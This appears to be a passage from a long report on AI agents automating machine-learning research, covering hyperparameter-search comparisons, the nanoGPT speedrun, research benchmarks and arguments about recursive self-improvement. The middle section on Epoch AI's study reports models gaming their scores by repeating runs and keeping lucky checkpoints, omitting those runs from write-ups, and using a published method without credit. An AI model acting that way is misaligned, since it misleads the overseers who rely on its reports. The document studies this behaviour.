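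The agent can change the architecture, the optimizer or any setting, but not the data or the scoring. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports a pace of about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

The score is validation bits per byte. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th correct word fragment in a held-out text of *B* bytes, the score is

−(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

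A lower score is better, because a model that predicts the text well could compress it into fewer bits. At a score of 0.99, the compressed text would take about one bit for each eight-bit byte of the original.

In Karpathy's first long run, on a script he had already tuned by hand, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. According to Fortune (2026), the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time to reach the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours before the changes to 1.80 hours after.

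The rule for accepting edits is hill climbing, but the proposals are far from blind, since the language model can use the code, earlier results and whatever it learned about similar models in training. An edit can also enlarge the search space by introducing a new kind of component.

Like any hill climber, the agent sometimes keeps an edit by luck. If all 700 edits had no effect and the scores differed only by chance, the *k*th edit would have a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of setting a new record. The search would then keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 edits on average, or about six. Some of the 20 kept edits may therefore be useless, but the larger model also trained faster, which chance gains on the small model would not have caused.

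The later *AutoScientists* (2026) ran a team of nine agents on the same task. They lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.978 in 75 experiments, seven of which produced improvements. About half of the gain came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update), which roughly doubled the number of updates in five minutes. A classical optimizer could have found that change too, because the batch size is a number in the script.

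### Nine methods with equal training time

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU training time each and repeated every search with three random seeds. Each trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes. All the searches started from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991.

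Eight of the methods searched the same 14 hyperparameters, including the network's depth, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of long-range and short-range attention. A program extracted the hyperparameters from the script, and Ferreira and colleagues set the range of each by hand. A trial that ran out of GPU memory received a score of 100, far worse than any real result.

The four classical methods were random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. Two others were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimization. One agent could only suggest values for the 14 settings, while another could rewrite the whole script, as in autoresearch. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Ferreira and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, in Centaur and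 in the agent that could rewrite the script.

### How TPE and CMA-ES choose the next trial

TPE sorts past trials by score and splits them into a small group of good ones and a larger group of the rest. It then estimates two densities: ℓ(*x*), which shows how common setting *x* is among the good trials, and *g*(*x*), which shows how common it is among the rest. TPE draws candidates from ℓ and tries the one with the highest ratio

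ℓ(*x*) / *g*(*x*).

If a learning rate of 0.02 is three times as common among good trials as among the rest, its ratio is 3. TPE always groups trials that run out of memory with the rest. This raises *g*, the density of settings in that group, around very deep networks and large batches, so TPE proposes them less often. The standard version treats each setting separately, so it can miss settings that work only in combination.

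CMA-ES draws its candidates from a bell-shaped distribution:

*x* = μ + σ*z*, where *z* ~ N(0, *C*).

The mean μ is the current best guess, σ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix *C* describes which settings should change together. After testing a group of candidates, CMA-ES moves μ towards the better ones and stretches *C* along the directions that led to them. It increases σ when successive moves point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. For example, if deeper networks need lower learning rates, CMA-ES adjusts *C* so that more candidates raise one and lower the other.

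CMA-ES needs many rounds to learn these patterns. It had only 16 rounds in the 2020 challenge, but here it had time for more than 300 trials.

### Results

The table shows the average of each method's best scores. The last column measures improvement from the starting score of 0.991.

| Method | Trials out of memory | Best score | Standard deviation between seeds | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
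| Agent limited to 14 settings (Qwen) | 1% | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version (Qwen) | 61% | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 0.0028 |
| Random search | 56% | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| LLAMBO, original version (Qwen) | 48% | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
| Agent editing code (Qwen) | 12% | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 0.0096 |
| CMA-ES | 16% | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 0.0125 |
| SMAC | 36% | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 0.0132 |
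| Agent editing code (Opus 4.6) | 5% | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 0.0140 |
| TPE | 11% | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 0.0142 |
| Centaur (Qwen) | 15% | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 0.0147 |
| Centaur (Opus 4.6) | 17% | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 0.0171 |

TPE improved on the starting score almost four times as much as random search did. The gap between them, 0.0105, is only about 1% of the score, but it is about five times the standard deviation between seeds, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

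The order of the next few methods is much less certain. TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 all scored within 0.0017 of each other, less than any of their standard deviations. CMA-ES ranged from 0.9741 with its best seed to 0.9829 with its worst. Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds each.

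Each search's reported result also comes from its best single trial, so it partly reflects luck. *AutoScientists* measured a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs of the same script with different seeds. With that much noise, the best of 280 equally good candidates would look about 0.003 better than it is. This luck helps every method, but it probably helps those that test many similar candidates near the optimum more than it helps random search.

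Ferreira and colleagues did not keep running random search until it matched TPE, so their results give no sample-efficiency factor. But they report that classical methods found equally good settings about four times as fast as the Qwen code-editing agent. Their comparison also does not include blind hill climbing, which makes small random changes to the default settings and keeps those that help. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much the language model's informed edits improved on the keep-or-undo rule alone.

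### Memory failures and narrow exploration

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than exploring widely. But TPE completed only 13% more trials than random search, which can hardly explain the nearly fourfold difference in improvement. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials and TPE in 11%, but each failure took less than 30 seconds, so the failures used little of the time budget. Random search averaged 568 trials and completed about 250, while TPE averaged 317 and completed about 282.

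A low failure rate seems mostly to indicate that a method has learned which settings work. SMAC ran out of memory in 36% of its trials and still scored almost as well as TPE. The agent limited to 14 settings had the lowest failure rate, at 1%, and the worst score.

That agent explored too little. Its average step between successful trials was equivalent to moving each numerical setting by 1.6% of its range, compared with about 11% for TPE. It stayed close to Karpathy's defaults, which were safe but left little room for improvement.

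Ferreira and colleagues also argue that language models of this size struggle to keep track of past trials. Their evidence is that both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, despite receiving the trial history. The evidence is weaker for the Optuna version because it hides failed trials from its surrogate. The original version included them and still failed 48% of the time.

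### How Centaur combines the two

Centaur gives the language model the optimizer's statistics to make up for the model's poor tracking of the search. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In about 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal along with μ, σ and *C*, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 results. The prompt includes advice to stay near μ when σ is small and to rely more on knowledge of neural networks when σ is large. The model can replace the proposal, which Qwen did every time. CMA-ES updates its statistics from all the results, including those from the model's suggestions.

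Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because its state is easy to describe in a prompt. The mean is an ordinary configuration, the step size is one number, and the covariance matrix can have labelled rows and columns. TPE's densities would be harder to describe.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model switched to short-range attention, which uses less memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit GPU hardware. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised configuration got the best score in that search up to that point.

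In that search, however, the language model made 32% of the proposals and produced 25% of the new best scores, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those from CMA-ES. The model's proposals may have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES into better regions. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, although this test used only two seeds.

Centaur scored almost as well with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.9766) as with the 27-billion-parameter version (0.9763), so it is unclear how much the model's knowledge mattered. Random changes to some of CMA-ES's proposals might have produced part of the same benefit, but none of the nine methods tested this. The better score with Opus 4.6 suggests that informed proposals did help.

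### More seeds and newer models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added more seeds and tested two more language models. TPE averaged 0.9755 over eight seeds, compared with 0.9768 in the paper, and CMA-ES averaged 0.9774. The updated results for Claude models, shown below, use eight seeds for Centaur with Opus 4.6 and five for the other combinations.

| Language model | Centaur | Agent limited to 14 settings | Agent editing code |
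|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9738 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.9764 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9780 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 |

The agent limited to 14 settings changed the most. It had barely improved on the defaults with Qwen, but it matched TPE with either Opus model. Its earlier failure therefore reflects Qwen's limitations more than those of language models in general. The original finding that classical methods consistently beat agents in a fixed search space does not hold for these stronger models.

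Centaur's lead is less secure. It still beat TPE with Opus 4.6, but not with Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. The one-sided p-value for Opus 4.6 was 0.055, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If none of the nine combinations in the table were better than TPE and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 40% of the time. That is a reason for caution, although the original paper had already singled out Centaur with Opus 4.6 as the best method.

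The training data of newer models may also include good settings for this script. Ferreira and colleagues removed their detailed trial logs from the public repository to reduce this risk.

Other groups have also combined a language model with an optimizer. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) paired a language model with a surrogate model that predicts how well the scripts proposed by the language model will perform. On autoresearch, this combination reduced bits per byte 2.4 times as much as the language model alone from the same starting point.

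Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, tested Centaur on other problems with Claude Opus 4.8 and ten seeds. Centaur did worse than Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization package, on all 11 problems where they ran both. They suggest that Centaur adapts too slowly because it starts with trials from CMA-ES alone and then calls the language model at a fixed rate.

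Their own system, Sara, lets the language model control the search. The model can query a Bayesian optimizer for predictions and proposals, narrow the search ranges or ignore the optimizer's suggestions. Without a task description, Sara did about as well as Ax on most problems. With one, it did much better than Ax on four simulated chemical reactions and slightly better on three neural-network tuning tasks. This suggests that the combination works when the model has relevant knowledge and can decide how to use the optimizer.

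The ranking of classical methods also varies between tasks. On the 30 tuning tasks in *AgentHPOBench* (2026), random search scored 0.325 and TPE 0.298 (higher is better), a difference well within the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 scored 0.347, not clearly better than random search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.5 by 0.122 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.207).

### Goals that reward new code

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted the autoresearch script to nine new goals. Each search had to reduce one measure, such as memory use or training time, while keeping the score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search had 100 experiments, all with the same training seed and up to ten minutes of training. The paper compared TPE with six agent systems that used Claude Opus 5, and all six beat TPE on every goal. The table shows five of the goals.

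| Cost to reduce | Original script | TPE | Sequential Search | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training text to reach the target (million tokens) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |
| Training time to reach the target (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 99 | 50 |

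TPE could change only a fixed list of hyperparameters, while the agents could rewrite the program. For example, agents saved parameters by storing one block of the network and applying it eight times, with separate scaling factors for each pass. TPE could not produce that design by changing the hyperparameters on its list. The comparison therefore shows the value of a larger search space and a language model that can use it, but not that agents choose hyperparameters better than TPE does.

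When the same agent systems used GPT-6 Astra, three of the six did worse than TPE on at least two goals, so using a language model did not by itself guarantee an advantage.

Sequential Search, the simplest agent system, tests one edit at a time and keeps those that meet the quality limit and reduce the cost. This is essentially the original autoresearch cycle. Sequential Search ranked second overall with both language models, ahead of several systems that evolve populations or maintain trees of hypotheses.

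### Inference costs and short training runs

Ferreira and colleagues counted only training time, not the time or money needed to run the language models. TPE chooses its next settings almost instantly on an ordinary processor. If a language model takes one minute per proposal, 300 proposals add five hours to a 24-hour search. On the other hand, their agents had no tools for looking up papers or documentation, and such tools might have improved their proposals.

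Five-minute trials may also favour changes that don't help in longer training. Chen and colleagues retrained six programs from their ten-minute searches for a full hour. One program reached a given quality after 30 minutes with 43% less training text than the original script needed. But by the end of the hour all six were behind the original, partly because some had reduced their learning rates almost to zero after less than half an hour.

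Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of discoveries from the short searches and let it combine and modify them for one-hour training. The resulting model had the same number of parameters as the original script's model but scored better, at 0.9112 bits per byte compared with 0.9295.

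## AI agents measured against human research progress

Researchers have also measured how much of human research progress AI agents can recover without help. On one track of a public contest with a single measurable goal, the best agent has recovered most of the human gain. On open-ended research questions, agents have fallen well short of human progress, even with large budgets.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

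The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants start from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text using eight H100 GPUs. They may change the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level GPU code. Every record comes with its code, so the records form an unusually complete log of human progress on one problem.

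METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records set by 36 contributors in a contest to shorten training time between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR 2026). Together the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR classified each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas sped up training by a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. One 30% speedup came from switching to a newly released attention library.

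Much of this human progress therefore came from catching up with existing research, and an agent could recover a large part of it without a new idea. New ideas became more common over time. Only one of the first 20 records relied on one, compared with a third of the later records.

### Muon and the first AI records

Muon, an optimizer, was the only invention among the early records. It cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

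Muon works on whole matrices of weights. For each matrix, it keeps a running average *M* of the gradient. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength:

*M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ,

where *U* and *V* contain the directions and Σ the strengths. In practice a few strengths are much larger than the rest, so an ordinary gradient step moves almost entirely along a few directions. Muon replaces *M* with *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes all the strengths equal. Lion does something similar for single weights, since it moves each one by the same amount.

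Computing *U* and *V* exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. In its simplest form, it scales *M* down to a matrix *X* with no strength above one and then repeats

*X* ← (3*X* − *XX*ᵀ*X*)/2.

Each round changes a strength *s* to (3*s* − *s*³)/2 and leaves the directions unchanged. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a longer formula of the same kind, which raises small strengths faster.

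By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. An agent from the company Hiverge replaced slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2%. Locus, from the company Intology, merged two GPU operations and saved about 0.9%. A third agent improved memory access. The fourth, Station, changed the learning-rate schedule and the length of the training texts. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

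Muon's 21% saving is an unusually demanding standard for judging the AI agents' savings of about 1%. The average record cut training time by about 4%, and METR found the four AI records not particularly different from a random sample of recent human ones. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. The teams did not disclose how much computation the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the work.

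### How much of the speedrun agents recover

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the easier task of reproducing 19 of the records. Agents received the previous record's script and, in some versions, a hint that ranged from pseudocode to a paper-like description of the improvement. Models from early 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

In May 2026, Intology tested newer agents in *NanoGPT-Bench*. Codex, Claude Code and an autoresearch agent recovered 9.3% of human progress. They spent most of their computation tuning hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but usually avoided implementing them.

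The share of human progress that agents recover depends heavily on whether they can copy human solutions. The speedrun's code is public, so a model may have been trained on later records or may find them online. METR lists this contamination among the main difficulties in interpreting agents' results. Starting agents from the latest record prevents direct copying, but the model's training data may still include published papers with the relevant ideas.

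Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much access to human work can matter. The experiment used a newer track of the speedrun that fixes the model and data, lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990.

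Both agents could read other contestants' submissions and relied on them heavily. Their best results used Contra-Muon, a human contributor's modification of Muon. Claude Code found it only because the researchers had restarted the agent, which then fetched the latest submissions. In a separate round, the agents could test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither improved on the baseline.

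The novelty rule was strict, however. By METR's classification, two-thirds of the later human records on the main track also relied on imported or adapted ideas, so they would not have counted under the same rule.

### Rediscovering a published training method

The research group Epoch AI tried to separate invention from copying by choosing a human method too recent for the models to have seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the further training that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text.

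The human method was SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics usually gives the model one number per attempt, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. But a failed program often also produces an error message. SDPO shows the model its own attempt together with the message, records how the probability of each word in the attempt changes, and trains the model to predict the new probabilities without seeing the message. A failed attempt then provides a correction for every word instead of a single score. The improvement came from noticing that earlier methods discarded useful information, which is a clear case of directed design.

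By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but its method also slowed training. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping lucky results. Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Any search that keeps the best of many noisy scores inflates its results this way, but the models' reasoning showed that they recognised the problem. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

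While Epoch was preparing the report, two newer models were released that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Epoch separately gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so not knowing the idea was only part of the difficulty. An agent also had to make the method work and decide whether a bad early result came from the method or from its own implementation.

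This was one task, and it set a high standard because SDPO is a published success. Nobody knows how many researchers tried to improve post-training at the same time and failed. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might often have fallen short of it too.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve, unlike the search for a better training method. The questions were the central ones from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its earlier data. An agent had to write a paper answering each question, and an author of the original study graded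 it as a conference submission.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls, additional money for GPUs and full web access. The original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the tabular paper 1, a strong rejection.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug. They repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the tests, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to five other weaknesses:

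- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. They drew broad conclusions from small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data.
- They responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research design, usually by adding caveats or making narrower claims.
- They rarely backed out of a failing approach. The agent on the tabular project rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could exist.
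- They managed their resources poorly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both exceeded the page limit, and the persona agent ended its exploration after five hours despite a plan for about 42.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design and interpretation. The agents had no option to report failure instead of writing a paper. But the graders mainly complained about weak data and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. Readers can check these complaints in the published reviews and, for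 the persona project, in the agent's paper.

The agents had six days, while the original authors had spent months on their work. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because the agents did not use all the time they had. The team based the computing budgets on the original authors' estimates of what the question would need.

### Agents that train other models

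Agents have done better on training jobs with a known recipe or a clear target. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model, from a loosely specified prompt. Sol had to find suitable settings, choose the GPUs, start the training and check that it ran correctly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an OpenAI employee later clarified that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Adapting it would have taken two senior researchers perhaps two extra weeks. This is a substantial saving, but it is evidence of engineering skill rather than an ability to invent training methods.

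Shi, He and colleagues, in *A-Evolve-Training*, compared an agent system at Amazon with human competitors in an NVIDIA contest. The system proposed changes to the data and training recipe of a 30-billion-parameter model, launched the runs and decided what to keep. After four rounds over several weeks with no human involvement, its model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard, where the best human submission scored 0.87. The system placed eighth of about 4,000. In its summary, A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the team calls the result narrow because it covers one benchmark and one starting model.

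*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve training algorithms more generally. Its ten research repositories each contain a different kind of algorithm, such as preference training or removing unneeded weights. An agent has four hours on one GPU to change the code, guided by a quick approximate score. Chi and colleagues then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the result with an evaluator the agent never sees.

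A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing, 0.1 matches the repository's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result. Across 290 attempts, the agents averaged 0.166, closing about 7% of the distance between the original algorithm and a perfect result. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse, scoring below 0.1.

These scores look low partly because a perfect score is unattainable on many of the tasks. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, and a submission that cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 would score only 0.37. No human researchers attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so the benchmark can't measure how far agents are behind people.

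Of the 263 agent submissions that changed anything, 141 altered only how the training ran, for example its length or hyperparameters, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example its objective or its data, and averaged 0.226. When Chi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents may therefore tune hyperparameters partly because they don't reason long enough to attempt anything else. More reasoning could also have improved the scores in other ways, so the shift toward changing how the model learned may not explain the whole gain.

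### Ideas, judgement and persistence

Agents' first ideas are often reasonable. Both graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Prime Intellect also thought its agents had a good range of ideas, although none of the novel ones worked.

AI agents tend to go wrong after an experiment fails. Prime Intellect's agents did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, so a good method could look bad. In the first round they dropped the optimizer SOAP too early, yet the best stacks from both agents in the last round included a form of it. Fable 5.1 may have made a similar mistake when it gave up on SDPO. In the persona project, the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting with each one it discarded.

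Agents are better at criticising a finished paper than at acting on the criticism. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the reviews listed fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

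METR has found that AI models show weak judgement in other kinds of research work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI agents sometimes stop early, but this is probably not their main problem. In Prime Intellect's first round, Claude Code treated its work as finished and was idle for about 22 hours, despite instructions to continue. Codex almost never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours tuning the same few settings, and its final result was slightly worse than Claude Code's.

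Kirgis and colleagues tested persistence more directly by repeating the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, a program restarted it and gave it a new review of its paper. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were still too small and it made no novel contribution. Sol did find a real data set with the kind of shift it was supposed to detect, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

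### Longer runs and larger budgets

Persistence is more useful when every trial returns a reliable score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger test on the optimizer track, with 153 runs by 18 models. The runs started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap six of the models closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
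|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 days |

More time helped the stronger models. Fable 5 gained as much in the following week as it had on the first day, when improvements were presumably easier to find. Muse Spark 1.1 gained almost nothing after the first day, so extra trials did not make up for a weaker model. The table lists each model's best result, and a typical run may have done worse. The measure also doesn't distinguish new ideas from combinations of published ones.

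Fable 5's 82% and the 9.3% in *NanoGPT-Bench* come from tests with different agents, budgets and rules, and the optimizer track allows far fewer kinds of change than the main speedrun. The two figures therefore do not show a ninefold improvement.

In a July 2026 study, METR compared AI agents with human researchers by cost. It defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the human on a larger one. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement on the main speedrun takes about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500.

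METR then ran six agents from record 78, when training took about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A horizon of $3,000 means that a human spending that amount would have caught up with the agent, which had improved training by about 1.2% at that point. With $10,000, a human would be expected to improve training by about 4%.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains vanished when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, so a more economical setup could have saved a lot of money. METR doubts it would have changed the horizons much, because progress had already slowed sharply. METR's "apple-picking"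 model predicts this pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau.

The estimate of human effort is very uncertain because it relies on two people's estimates of their own time. The speedrun also records only the ideas that worked, so contributors may have spent many more hours on failures than the estimate includes. If so, the agents' horizons would be longer.

The main speedrun was probably a harder test than the optimizer track. Its contestants had been improving the code for almost two years, so fewer easy gains remained. METR also does not describe results for Fable 5, the strongest model in Prime Intellect's table.

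### Models released since October 2026

Tests of newer models show the same contrast between measurable goals and open-ended work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities AI research requires are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026), from the same month, described a benchmark of 25 machine learning research challenges in which agents must design their own experiments and measures of success. Each agent had 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs, and all five models tested fell below the target.

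In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of general ability, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Agents can speed up research without completing whole projects alone, and the evidence from inside AI companies is more favourable to them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of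 the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI has published figures that also show faster progress. They measure how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after initial training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Better algorithms, whether designed by people or agents, could explain this, but so could more computing power or more code in the training data.

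## What the gains imply for AI systems that improve AI

If good designers need far fewer trials than blind search, an AI system that designs AI well could speed up its own improvement. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The argument that it would be fast has four premises:

- Directed design improves AI much faster than blind search does.
- AI systems can become good designers of AI.
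- Better choices of what to try make research as a whole faster.
- Each improvement makes AI a better designer, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

The experiments described so far mostly test whether directed design beats blind search and whether AI can do directed design. Forecasters disagree more about how much faster research would become and whether the gains would compound.

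### Natural selection and human engineers

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the argument by comparing engineers with natural selection. Natural selection is a blind local search, since mutations are random and tend to spread only if they help. Suppose a mutation raises its bearer's fitness to 1 + *s* times the average. It then has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of *N*, which takes about

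2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so. An engineer who finds a 3% improvement can put it in the next version of the product.

Natural selection also can't work towards a design whose intermediate stages are useless. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times even though wheels are very efficient. The program optimizer STOKE had the same difficulty when it started from working machine code.

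Despite these handicaps, natural selection produced human intelligence, and Yudkowsky sees no sign that later steps were harder than earlier ones. Our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. Engineers can plan ahead, so each step should be no harder for them than it was for natural selection. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI that redesigns itself either to stall, because it can't yet make significant improvements, or to improve at an accelerating rate.

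Fossils date species but don't measure how much cognition improved between them. Selection for intelligence may also have intensified over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread, so the return on each one cannot have fallen far. This is reasonable for brains, but it rests on a single lineage and is weak evidence about neural networks.

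The assumption that a designer's task is never harder than blind search also fails in some of the experiments. The Qwen agent limited to 14 settings did worse than random search, and on bit-vector programs a guide based on function frequencies did worse than no guide. A designer can always run a blind search as one of its tools, so it should do worse only if it persists with a bad idea. Kirgis and colleagues found that research agents often persist with failing approaches.

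### The origin of learning algorithms and search spaces

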